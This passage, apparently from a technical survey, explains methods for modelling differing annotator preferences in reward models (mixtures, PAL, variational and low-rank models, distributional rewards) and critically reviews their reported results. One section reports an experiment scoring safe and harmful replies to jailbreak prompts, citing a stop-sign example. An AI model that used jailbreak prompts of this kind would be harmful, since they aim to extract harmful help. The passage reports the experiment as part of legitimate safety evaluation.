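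The scoring also favours methods with several policies, because for each country the researchers reported whichever policy had the highest margin on that country's test data. The same policy could be best for several countries, so the scores don't show that each of the four policies matches a different country.

In the simulation with three personality types, dividing the data lowered accuracy for the type without an opposite. Ordinary DPO predicted that type's choices with 67% accuracy, slightly better than EM-DPO with either two or three options. But its accuracy was only 53% and 51% for the two opposed types, where EM-DPO with three options did better.

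### A small test on real annotators

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, looked for groups among the annotators who judged a well-known set of Reddit summaries. They trained a reward model based on GPT-Neo-1.3B together with a short vector for each annotator. They then divided 21 annotators into two clusters by the similarity of their vectors and trained a separate reward model for each cluster.

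A single reward model picked the preferred summary in 52.1% of test comparisons, compared with 53.2% and 52.7% for the two cluster models. All three figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the paper gives no margins of error, so the results are very weak evidence for two groups.

The similarities between vectors are also weak evidence. With vectors of eight numbers, the strongest similarities the paper lists are 0.80 and −0.88, on a scale from −1 to 1. The 21 annotators form 210 pairs, so about two pairs would have similarities above 0.8 or below −0.8 even if the vectors were random. With vectors of 16 numbers, the paper lists different pairs, with similarities of at most 0.45.

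The data may contain little disagreement, because the dataset's creators selected annotators for agreement. The study is preliminary and used a small, old model, but it shows how different the problem looks when researchers haven't built the groups into the data.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

One person may want a short answer to a coding question and a long one about history. An annotator with a fixed group can't represent this. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, let the weights vary with the prompt:

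$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sum_k f_k(x)\; \sigma\big(r_k(x,y_w) - r_k(x,y_l)\big)$$

A small network, the router, reads the prompt $x$ and produces the weights $f_k(x)$, which add up to one. The reward models are output heads on a frozen 3-billion-parameter network. An extra term in the loss pulls the weights towards equality to prevent one head from dominating, which makes the weights unreliable as estimates of group sizes. *MiCRo* doesn't use annotator identifiers, so it can treat comparisons made by the same person as coming from different components.

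Shen and colleagues tested *MiCRo* on two datasets that rate responses by several criteria. They turned the ratings for each criterion into comparisons, mixed them together and hid which criterion each came from. The hidden "groups" in this test are criteria, such as clarity or humour, rather than sets of people.

On RPR, which has nine criteria, a single reward model predicted 65.9% of test comparisons correctly on average. The best head for each criterion averaged 92.1% with prompt-dependent weights and about 87% with fixed weights, so most of the improvement came from having several heads. On HelpSteer2, which has five criteria, a single reward model reached 76.3%, compared with 81.1% for the best heads.

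Those figures depend on knowing in advance which head suits each criterion. To find the right head automatically, Shen and colleagues retrained the router on 50 examples per criterion with a description of what the user wants, such as instructions that are easy to follow. For each example, they multiplied each head's current weight by $P_k^{1/\tau}$, rescaled the weights to sum to one, and trained the router to predict the result. With $\tau = 1$, this would be the soft-assignment formula, but they set $\tau$ to 0.001 or 0.0001, which raises the probabilities to the 1,000th or 10,000th power and makes the assignment almost hard.

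With the retrained router, accuracy was 82.2% on RPR and 78.3% on HelpSteer2. The system did worse than the single reward model on creativity and storytelling. Shen and colleagues attribute such results to the small number of examples, and accuracy on these criteria rose when they supplied more.

The large gain on RPR is also partly due to the training data, which was designed to combine conflicting criteria. When Shen and colleagues trained on a large collection of ordinary comparisons and tested on RPR, a single reward model reached 80.0% and *MiCRo* 81.1%.

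*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) trains a mixture of policies with a version of DPO and weights each policy according to the prompt. This suits differences in preference that depend on the topic or task. When two people want different answers to the same prompt, the weights must also depend on information about the person.

### Choosing the number of groups

Researchers usually train mixtures with different numbers of groups and compare them on held-out data. Chidambaram and colleagues found that accuracy showed no trend as they added groups, while the reward margin peaked at four groups or rose only slightly beyond that. They used four groups for both datasets, although one dataset contained three simulated types. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of policies, and computing time grows at least as fast.

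Testing each group with its best component favors large mixtures, because every extra component is another chance to do well. A fairer test is to hold back whole annotators, use some of their choices to calculate $\gamma_{ik}$, and predict the rest with the weighted mixture. For the annotator who belongs to group 1 with probability 0.85, if model 1 gives their next choice a probability of 0.9 and model 2 gives it 0.3, the mixture's prediction is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.3, or 0.81. A developer can stop adding groups when these predictions stop improving.

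Too many components generally do less harm than too few. Shen and colleagues found that accuracy on RPR was lower with one or five heads, then stayed stable as they added more. The extra heads made the router harder to train, so it needed more labelled examples.

Another approach sets a maximum and lets the fitting procedure decide how many components to use. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, allow up to five, with a prior that favours putting most of the weight on a few. If the components have weights $\pi_k$, the effective number is

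$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k\Big)$$

Two equal components give 2, while weights of 59%, 26% and 15% give about 2.6.

Chawla and colleagues checked their method on synthetic data with known components. It recovered one, two or three components well but five less reliably, with most of the error in the smallest ones. They put the limit at four components, although they describe no test with four. Recovery failed when many components had similar scores, and it failed with any number of components when most choices were random. Some of their results on real data have effective numbers of components close to the maximum, up to 4.89, so those components need extra caution.

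### Signs that the groups are wrong

**Empty and duplicate components.** A component with almost no weight is easy to spot and remove, but duplicates are less obvious. *MiCRo*'s ten heads for RPR mostly learned just two patterns. Three heads favoured clear, rigorous and accurate responses and usually rejected creative ones, while six did roughly the opposite. Shen and colleagues suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated on held-out data.

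Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that their method's results depend on its random starting point. A developer should run it several times and check whether the same people are grouped together each time, ignoring the arbitrary group numbers. Chawla and colleagues ran four chains of calculations for each of their 29 fits, and four of the fits failed their checks for stable results.

A sensible starting assignment of annotators to groups may help. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how often they agree with each other, without training a reward model first. This works only if enough annotators have judged the same items.

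**Components that track length.** Two of the five heads for HelpSteer2 predicted the more verbose response over 92% of the time but were much worse than the other three at predicting the more helpful one. Verbosity was one of the criteria in that dataset, so those heads had learned a real criterion. In ordinary comparisons, a similar component might only reflect people who skim and choose the longer answer. Testing it on pairs of equal length would show whether it has learned anything else.

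**Components that track carelessness.** Annotators also differ in how closely their choices follow their preferences, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out. A common remedy is to multiply the score gap between two responses by a consistency parameter for each annotator. Suppose everyone has the same preferences and two responses differ by 2 points. Someone with a parameter of 1 picks the better response 88% of the time, and someone with a parameter of 0.25 does so 62% of the time. A mixture without this parameter may separate them into two groups whose scores differ only in scale.

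Chawla and colleagues handle the problem by assuming that a share $\alpha_k$ of the choices in each component are coin flips, so the chance of choosing the first response is $\alpha_k/2 + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\text{gap})$. *PEBS* (2026) instead estimates differences in calibration for each annotator and uses partial pooling to stabilise the estimates.

**Small groups misassigned to large ones.** If group 1 in the earlier example holds only 5% of people, the annotator who made three choices has a 0.23 probability of belonging to it. Most of the weight of their comparisons then goes to the other group's reward model, even though group 1's model fits their choices better. Three more choices like the first three would raise the probability to 0.62.

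Hard assignment avoids this but can put too many people from other groups in the small group's cluster. Suppose 50 of 1,000 annotators belong to a small group and the procedure misplaces 10% of each group. The small cluster then contains 45 of its own members and 95 people from the majority, so its reward model learns mostly from the majority. More comparisons per person help in both cases. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) adds another remedy, a set of features shared by all groups, so that a small group's reward model doesn't have to learn everything from that group's data.

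### Components are not necessarily groups of people

A mixture finds patterns that help predict choices, and these patterns can arise without social groups. Chawla and colleagues mainly studied the choices of seven language models, which answered the same questions many times. For most of these models, describing the choices required more than one component on at least some tasks, even though each model was a single respondent. The mixture often predicted held-out comparisons better than a single ranking did.

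Several components reflected factual mistakes. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of 50 US cities, two components with a combined weight of 41% ranked Denver third, while the largest component ranked it 41st. This statistical pattern looks the same as one produced by two different value systems.

The method also found three components in people's answers to the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. The largest, with a weight of 59%, represented a preference for saving children and pregnant women. The second (26%) represented a preference for saving law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives. The third (15%) had no clear interpretation.

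These percentages are shares of comparisons. The analysis pooled everyone's answers, so it can't show whether 26% of people consistently protect those of high status or whether many people do so occasionally. Linking each person's judgements would distinguish these cases, but even a stable cluster may not correspond to any recorded label.

Before naming a component after a group, a developer should compare its members with any recorded labels, read the responses it scores highest, and ask some members whether the description fits. Reading the responses also helps catch harmful preferences, which a mixture can learn as easily as harmless ones. Shen and colleagues recommend testing each head on safety data and disabling any that gives unusually high scores to responses annotators rejected.

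## Placing each annotator in a shared preference space

A mixture of reward models sorts people into a few discrete types, so it fits someone between two types poorly. An alternative is to represent each annotator as a vector (a list of numbers) and train one reward model that takes the vector as an extra input. Annotators with similar tastes get similar vectors, so a hidden group appears as a cluster in the shared vector space, and a person with mixed tastes can fall between two clusters.

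These positions differ from the membership probabilities in a mixture model. A mixture model assumes that each person belongs wholly to one group, so a 70% probability of belonging to group 1 reflects uncertainty about which group that is, and more comparisons usually push the probability towards 0% or 100%. In a shared space, a weight of 0.7 means that the person's taste is itself a blend, and more comparisons only make the estimate of that weight more precise.

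### PAL: people and responses as points

PAL, the method of Chen and colleagues, builds on a model that the psychologist Clyde Coombs published in 1950. Every option is a point in a space, and each person has an ideal point. People tend to choose whichever option is nearer their ideal. For prompts and responses, this becomes

$$P_i(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = h\Big(\lVert f(x,y_2)-f(a_i)\rVert^2-\lVert f(x,y_1)-f(a_i)\rVert^2\Big),\qquad a_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}\,p_k$$

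A frozen model turns each prompt and response into a vector, and a small trained network $f$ maps these vectors into a space where distance reflects preference. Annotator $i$ has an ideal point $a_i$ in this space. A function $h$, such as the logistic function, converts the difference between two responses' squared distances from $a_i$ into the probability that the annotator prefers one to the other. Each $a_i$ is a weighted average of $K$ prototypes $p_k$, which are typical ideal points shared by all annotators. Only the weights $w_{ik}$, which are nonnegative and sum to one, are specific to each annotator.

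Suppose there are two prototypes, at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and $f$ leaves all positions unchanged. An annotator with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal point at (1, 0). The squared distance from that point is 1 for a response at (1, 1) and 4 for a response at (3, 0), so with the logistic function this annotator picks the first response 95% of the time. An annotator with the weights swapped has an ideal point at (3, 0) and picks the first response less than 1% of the time.

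Training starts with random prototypes and weights. At each step, PAL takes a batch of comparisons, computes the annotators' ideal points and measures how far each response is from them. It then adjusts $f$, the prototypes and the weights together so that chosen responses are closer to those points than rejected ones. In a second version of PAL, the ideal point also depends on the prompt, so a person's taste can vary with the topic.

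The procedure for a new person is much cheaper:

1. Freeze $f$ and the prototypes.
2. Until the person has answered any questions, use the average ideal point of the known annotators.
3. Collect some comparisons and fit only the person's $K$ weights.
4. Use the resulting ideal point to predict their other choices.

With two prototypes, there is only one free number to fit. In a test with simulated people, accuracy with two prototypes levelled off quickly as new people answered more questions. Using more prototypes required more answers.

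PAL can't represent every annotator accurately, because a weighted average of the prototypes always lies between them. In the example, PAL can only place ideal points on the line segment between (0, 0) and (4, 0). Its predictions for someone whose ideal point is (2, 5) will be poor, however many questions that person answers. Chen and colleagues suggest adding prototypes over time as such people arrive.

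### PAL on artificial and real differences

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on both artificial and real differences between annotators. For the artificial test, they divided the users of an image dataset into two groups and tinted some of the images. One group always preferred blue tints and the other red. When every pair contained a tinted image, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, compared with 75.4% for a single reward model.

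In this test, anyone who knew a user's group could predict the user's choice in every pair from the colour alone. Without the group, the colour was almost useless, because one group preferred blue images and the other rejected them. PAL also trained on an average of more than a thousand comparisons per user and was tested on the same users.

PAL was tested on real comparisons of Reddit summaries by the ten annotators who had made the most. With one prototype, which gives everybody the same ideal point, it predicted 59.28% of these annotators' choices. Accuracy was 59.66% with five prototypes and 59.51% with ten. Ten are enough for each annotator to have their own, but accuracy was only 0.2 points higher than with one. For other annotators, PAL used the average ideal point and predicted 59.20%, 59.45% and 59.15% of choices with 1, 5 and 10 prototypes, so these figures don't measure how well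 it adapts to a new person.

The contrast shows that PAL can recover a difference that is large, consistent and easy to see in the data. It doesn't show how common such differences are, or prove that the summary annotators all had the same taste. The dataset's rubric and its selection of annotators both favoured agreement, so little disagreement may have remained. PAL also used a small general-purpose sentence encoder to represent the summaries, which may have missed whatever the annotators disagreed about. A later comparison with richer features found larger gains on the same dataset, though not in every setting.

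### Variational preference learning

PAL has to fit weights for each new person. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, trained a network to produce the person's vector directly. This network, the encoder, reads a set of comparisons by one person and outputs a probability distribution over a vector $z$. The reward model then scores responses using $z$ as an extra input. The two networks train together to maximise

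$$\mathbb{E}_i\Big[\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\mathcal{D}_i)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big]\;-\;\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\mathcal{D}_i)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_i$ is the set of comparisons by annotator $i$, and $q(z\mid\mathcal{D}_i)$ is the distribution that the encoder produces from them. The prior $p(z)$ is the distribution for an annotator about whom nothing is known, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull towards it. The first term is the usual reward-model objective with the vector added. The second term keeps an annotator's distribution close to the prior unless moving away improves the predictions enough.

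The encoder can place a new person in the preference space from their answers to a few questions, without further training. It gives a distribution over possible positions, and the spread shows how uncertain the placement still is, which helps a developer choose informative questions. In simulated control tasks, choosing questions this way halved the number needed to reach the same performance.

Training a policy on these rewards raises another difficulty. Poddar and colleagues found that scores came out on very different scales for different vectors. If scores run from 0 to 50 for one person and from 0 to 2 for another, a policy that trains on both will mostly learn to please the first. Their remedy replaces each raw score with the average probability that the response would beat an alternative $y'$:

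$$\tilde r(x,y,z)=\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y,z)-r(x,y',z)\big)\big]$$

The rescaled reward is always between 0 and 1. It is a Borda count for a single person, so it also compresses strong preferences. The rescaling improved success rates in a simulated maze, but Poddar and colleagues trained policies only for navigation and robot tasks. In their language experiments, they trained only reward models.

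Those experiments simulated people with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated responses on several criteria. Each simulated person chose according to one criterion. With two types of people, one choosing by helpfulness and the other by honesty, a GPT-2 version of the method predicted 74.8% of choices, compared with 49.8% for a single reward. With four types, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. When everyone was of one type, the method performed about as well as a single reward (77.2% against 77.0%).

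The two-type result is less impressive than it looks. The researchers had removed every pair on which the two types agreed, so a single ranking could match only one type on each remaining pair. The method also used eight earlier choices from each person, all from a fixed pool of 100 questions. This setup resembles a standard survey more than the feedback people give in ordinary use.

### When the vector has no effect

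The reward model can learn to predict choices without using the vector. Kim and Kim (2026) found this when they tested the method with newer models in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The table gives accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B and includes their modified version of the method.

| Simulated people | Single reward | Variational preference learning | Swap-guided version |
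|---|---|---|---|
| Two types who disagree only about cats and dogs | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100.0% |
| Two types: helpfulness or honesty | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Four types | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

With four types, the encoder gave everyone nearly the same vector at all three values of $\lambda$ that Kim and Kim tried, which statisticians call posterior collapse. Kim and Kim suggest two causes. First, choices are noisy and long texts are hard to compress, so the vector is unreliable early in training and the reward model comes to depend on it less. Second, the prompt and responses alone are enough to predict many choices. Once the vector no longer helps, the encoder can bring the penalty to zero by returning the prior for everyone.

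Collapse can't be the whole explanation, though. In the test with helpfulness and honesty, 91% of the vector's dimensions still varied between people, yet accuracy was no better than with a single reward, so vectors can differ between people without containing useful information about their preferences.

The new figures aren't directly comparable with the original ones. A single reward scored 62.6% with two types, so Kim and Kim's version of the data evidently includes pairs on which the types agree. Kim and Kim also used small positive values of $\lambda$, whereas Poddar and colleagues set it to zero for the UltraFeedback tests, which removes the pull towards the prior.

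Kim and Kim's diagnostic is easy to reuse. Take one person's comparisons, swap the winner and loser in each, and run the encoder again, as if for an imaginary person with the opposite tastes. If the output hardly changes, the encoder isn't recording preferences. In a model that worked, the swap reversed the sign of the distribution's mean $\mu$ and left its log-variance $\ell$ unchanged. Their modified version adds a loss that encourages this pattern:

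$$\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big)+\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, and $\eta$ balances the two terms. The loss is zero when the mean reverses direction exactly and the log-variance keeps its direction. This loss and two changes to the networks together prevented collapse in every UltraFeedback setting and added less than 2% to computing time. All the people in these tests were simulated, so a benefit for real people has not yet been shown.

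### Low-rank reward models

A simpler design does without an encoder. A low-rank reward model gives each response a few base scores, and each person's reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{b=1}^{B}w_{ib}\,R_b(x,y)$$

Rewards can be arranged in a table with a row for each person and a column for each response. If a few base scores explain most of the table, the product of two much smaller tables can approximate it, one with each person's weights and the other with each response's base scores. Recommender systems use the same idea to predict a person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes.

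Bose, Xiong and colleagues developed one version in *LoRe* (2025), and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues developed another in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025). *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) is a related paper. LoRe differs from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the technique behind group adapters. In their experiments, Bose and colleagues took 4,096 features from an existing reward model and trained a single layer to turn them into base scores. A person's weights in LoRe can't be negative and must add up to one, so LoRe can't represent someone who dislikes what a base score measures unless another base score captures the opposite taste. Shenfeld and colleagues allow negative weights but penalise large ones.

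Suppose LoRe has learned two base scores in training, one tracking detail and the other warmth, and is now fitting a new person who has compared three pairs of responses. For each pair, the table shows how the chosen response's scores differ from the rejected one's, where $w$ is the person's weight on detail and $1-w$ is their weight on warmth.

| | Detail | Warmth | Gap in the person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
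| Pair 1 | +3 | −1 | $4w-1$ |
| Pair 2 | +2 | −2 | $4w-2$ |
| Pair 3 | −1 | +3 | $3-4w$ |

The first two choices suggest a high $w$ and the third a low one. With equal weights, the model gives the three choices probabilities of 73%, 50% and 73%, whose product is 0.27. With all the weight on detail, the product is 0.23. The product is highest, at 0.33, when $w=0.70$, where the probabilities are 86%, 69% and 55%. The model then predicts a 75% chance that this person will choose a response that is 2 points more detailed and 1 point less warm.

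With only three answers, however, the standard error of $w$ is about 0.33, so the person might well care about both qualities equally. Thirty similar answers would reduce the standard error to about 0.10.

Fitting a new person is easy because the base scores are fixed, so the problem is an ordinary logistic regression with no misleading local optima. Learning the base scores and everyone's weights together is harder, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that results varied widely between runs. They therefore start from a singular value decomposition of the recorded choices, a standard way to approximate a large table with thinner ones, and refine it with the usual loss.

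The individual base scores in the model are not identifiable, because rotating the axes of the space and changing everyone's weights to match gives exactly the same predictions. A base score that seems to measure warmth may therefore be an accident of one training run. It is safer to look at which people are close together and which responses they choose than to name the axes.

### Choosing the next question

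Shenfeld and colleagues also reduce the number of answers they need by choosing each question in light of the previous ones. If $d$ is the difference in base scores between two responses, they look for the pair that maximises

$$d^\top H^{-1}d,\qquad H=\sum_s \sigma'(g_s)\,d_s d_s^\top+\lambda I$$

The sum runs over past questions. For question $s$, $d_s$ is the difference in base scores, $g_s$ is the predicted reward gap and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function, which is largest when the person is nearly indifferent. The penalty on large weights is $\lambda$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix $H$ measures how much information the answers so far give about each direction, so the formula favours directions that are still uncertain.

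For example, suppose a person has answered two questions in which the responses differed by 2 points in detail and not at all in warmth. If the person was almost indifferent both times and $\lambda=1$, then $H$ has 3 on the diagonal for detail and 1 for warmth. Another question like these scores 4/3, while one in which the responses differ by 2 points only in warmth scores 4, so the next question is about warmth. A language model writes two responses with roughly that difference.

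According to Shenfeld and colleagues, 10 to 20 answers are enough to determine a person's weights. With simulated people, the personalised reward outperformed a standard reward model after five answers. In a test with real people, personalised responses beat GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time. Some of this advantage may come from qualities most participants liked, because the comparison was with the default model rather than one tuned to the average participant.

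### Adapting through examples in the prompt

A transformer, the type of network behind language models, can also adapt to a person from examples of their choices in its input, without anyone fitting or storing a vector. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained transformers to predict a person's next choice from earlier ones, aiming to handle people unlike any in the training data.

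A transformer with a single, simplified layer provably makes wrong predictions for some people, even with unlimited comparisons. For each earlier comparison, this model subtracts the features of the rejected response from those of the chosen one. It then averages these differences and multiplies the average by a fixed matrix to estimate the person's weights.

For example, suppose each comparison varies one feature by 1 point. If someone's weight on that feature is $\theta$, their choices average $\tanh(\theta/2)$, which is 0.46 for a weight of 1 and 0.96 for a weight of 4. The weight is four times as large, but the average only about doubles. Scaling the averages to recover the weight of 1 correctly gives an estimate of 2.1 for the weight of 4. This error can reverse a prediction for someone with weights of 4 and 1 on two features. If one response is 1 point higher than another on the first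 feature and 3 points lower on the second, the person's true reward gap is 4 − 3 = 1, but the model estimates 2.1 − 3 = −0.9.

This error comes from using a fixed matrix to invert a nonlinear relationship. Under the Bradley-Terry model, enough varied comparisons determine a person's weights, and logistic regression can find them. The theorem is therefore narrower than the basic limit of learning from choices alone that Sun and colleagues describe.

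Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose, since stronger preferences tend to produce faster decisions. Coding choices as 1 and −1, a standard model of decision-making implies

$$\text{reward gap}=\frac12\times\frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average response time}}$$

The ratio removes the curve, so a fixed matrix is enough. The method estimates the averages by pooling annotators who have the same preferences, which assumes the developer can already identify them.

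For simulated people unlike those in training, adding response times raised the accuracy of a GPT-2 version from 69.4% to 87.5%. In a study of 42 real people choosing between foods, the model predicted new people's choices from 16 examples with 63.1% accuracy, which rose to 70.5% with response times. Neither test involved language, and response times would be harder to interpret for a chatbot because people take longer to read long replies.

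Few-shot preference optimization, which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a language model on synthetic preference data and aims to adapt it to a real user from a few comparisons. Sun and colleagues class it as meta-learning, in which a model is trained to adapt to many different users so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. A developer can generate far more synthetic users than they could recruit real ones, but the model then learns from the differences between simulated users, which may not be the ones that matter between real people.

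Written value profiles replace the vector with text. A language model reads someone's earlier choices and writes a description, such as "wants direct answers and distrusts appeals to authority", which then goes into the prompt of the reward model or policy. Nam and colleagues (2025) train a model to write summaries of users' preferences, and Kim and Kim cite them for the point that a single vector can't easily hold what long texts reveal about a person. People can read a profile and correct it, which they can't do with a vector. But a language model may read too much into a phrase, much as chat models exaggerated the effect of demographic labels.

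### Accuracy for new people

Bose and colleagues compared three of these methods with a single reward on two sets of real judgements, all with the same 4,096 features. The table shows accuracy for people whose choices were not in the training data. In the summary tests, the models trained on either 100 or 150 comparisons from each of 20 annotators, and 20 new annotators then supplied 50 comparisons each. In PRISM, 643 new participants supplied about four comparisons each.

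| Method | Summaries, trained on 100 per annotator | Summaries, trained on 150 per annotator | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 60.0% | 64.3% | 61.0% |
| Variational preference learning | 62.1% | 62.7% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 64.9% | 63.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe | 66.2% | 66.7% | 71.0% |

On summaries, all three methods beat the single reward with the smaller training set, but only LoRe beat it with the larger one. LoRe's lead over the single reward shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4. The single reward improved by more than 4 points with the extra data, so it probably still had too little. The experiment used less than a tenth of the roughly 2,000 training comparisons available from each annotator, and a single reward trained on all of them might narrow the gap further.

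Results on PRISM show why a developer should test on new people. PAL predicted 70.8% of choices for participants in the training data, compared with 64.0% for the single reward. For new participants, PAL scored 2 percentage points below the single reward, and variational preference learning scored almost 3 points below it. Four comparisons were too few for either method to place a new participant accurately. In tests with varying numbers of examples, both methods improved little as the number increased, while LoRe's accuracy rose steadily.

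LoRe's 10-point gain on PRISM is surprisingly large for about four answers per person, since 50 answers per person produced much smaller gains on summaries. PRISM's international participants had no guidelines to follow, so their preferences may have differed more. But four answers are usually too few to estimate a person's weights well, and Bose and colleagues ran all the methods themselves. An independent replication would make the result much more convincing.

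LoRe also did well on simulated people, predicting 93.3% of new people's choices after seeing nine answers from each, compared with 86.4% for a single reward. The test suited LoRe unusually well because Bose and colleagues had built each simulated person's preferences as a weighted sum of ten reward models, the same structure LoRe assumes.

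## Learning a spread of preferences from anonymous comparisons

A developer can place people in a shared preference space only if the data record which comparisons came from the same person. Many datasets instead contain one anonymous judgement of each pair of responses, or several that add up to a vote, such as 70% for one response and 30% for the other. A developer can't learn from these data why people disagree, but can still represent the disagreement in the model. One way is to predict a spread of scores for each response instead of a single score. Another is to train several reward functions that rank responses differently from one another as often as the annotators do.

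### A distribution of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning in 2023, in the same paper as their result on the Borda count. The simpler version of their reward model outputs a mean $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $s(y)$ for each response, which together describe a normal distribution of scores. The chance that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is the chance that a random draw from its distribution is the higher of the two:

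$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y_1)-\mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2+s(y_2)^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A categorical version instead assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores, so it can also represent a response that people either love or hate.

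The spread doesn't come from a shortage of data, and more comparisons won't remove it. It comes from hidden context, such as who the annotator was. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading the responses with the widest spreads before deploying a model. To summarise a whole dataset, they use

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[s(y)^2]}$$

which is 1 if the responses themselves account for all the variation in scores, and falls as hidden disagreement grows.

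A developer can also train a policy to be cautious. The policy then maximises a low quantile of the score instead of the mean, such as the value that a response has a 99% chance of exceeding. For a normal distribution this is $\mu - 2.33\,s$, so disagreement about a response lowers its score.

The original experiment applied this to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Annotators had judged half of the training comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The researchers combined the two halves without labeling which criterion applied to each comparison. They then used each reward model to score pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, with one safe and one harmful reply in each pair.

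| Reward model | Training data | Scored the harmful reply higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, using the mean | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the mean | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
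| Categorical, cautious | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

One prompt asked for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful reply had a higher mean score because it was more helpful, but also a wider spread, so the cautious score favoured the refusal. All of the improvement in the table comes from using the cautious score. When the researchers used the means instead, the distributional models chose the harmful reply more often than the single-score model did.

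A lower $r^2$ also revealed the mixture. For the mean-and-variance model, it was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the combination. But the categorical model gave 0.53 on the harmlessness data alone, so a developer can use $r^2$ to compare datasets only under the same version of the method, and a single value doesn't measure the amount of disagreement.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It tested reward models, not chatbots trained on them, and it used jailbreaks from 2023. The hidden difference was also between two sets of instructions, not two groups of people. Caution has a drawback when the disagreement is about values. If half of annotators value a reply that draws on the user's faith and half dislike it, a cautious policy will tend to choose a blander one.

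### Why comparisons don't determine the spread

A cautious policy works only if the model has the right spread for each response, and comparisons alone don't determine it. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B. The mean-and-variance model fits this perfectly if A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.8, and B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.63. It fits equally well if the two standard deviations are swapped. In the first case the cautious scores are −3.2 for A and −1.5 for B, so the policy picks B. After the swap they are −0.5 for A and −4.2 for B, so it picks A.

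Comparisons with other responses to the same prompt can narrow the possibilities, but never to just one. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that adding the usual arbitrary constant to all the means changes no predicted choice, and neither does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number.

A similar problem affects comparisons between prompts. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a Bradley-Terry model in which choices are noisier on some prompts than on others. A score gap of 1 with a noise scale of 1 produces a 73% majority, and so does a gap of 3 with a noise scale of 3. They prove that known margins, expressed in the same units as the reward, can sometimes determine the scale. A single pair of responses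 is never enough, and most prompts in their training data have only one.

### Fixing the scale with two anchor labels

Fang and colleagues solve the problem by adding judgements of single responses. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels that record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. Together the labels amount to a rating of bad, normal or good. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the chances that a response passes each threshold, then

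$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$$

With thresholds of −1 and 1, a response that passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 16% of the time has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A response with rates of 69% and 31% also has a mean of 0, but its standard deviation is 2. Annotators comparing the two responses would split evenly, so the comparison would not show that opinions of the second vary twice as much.

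Training fits the model to the vote shares and the anchor labels together. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset with several judgements per pair. RewardBench and PPE-P are public tests of reward models. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier score | PPE-P accuracy |
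|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 78.7% | 0.168 | 60.3% |
| Anchors from the Skywork reward model | 82.7% | 0.147 | 63.0% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.9% | 0.167 | 61.4% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.8% | 0.141 | 61.4% |

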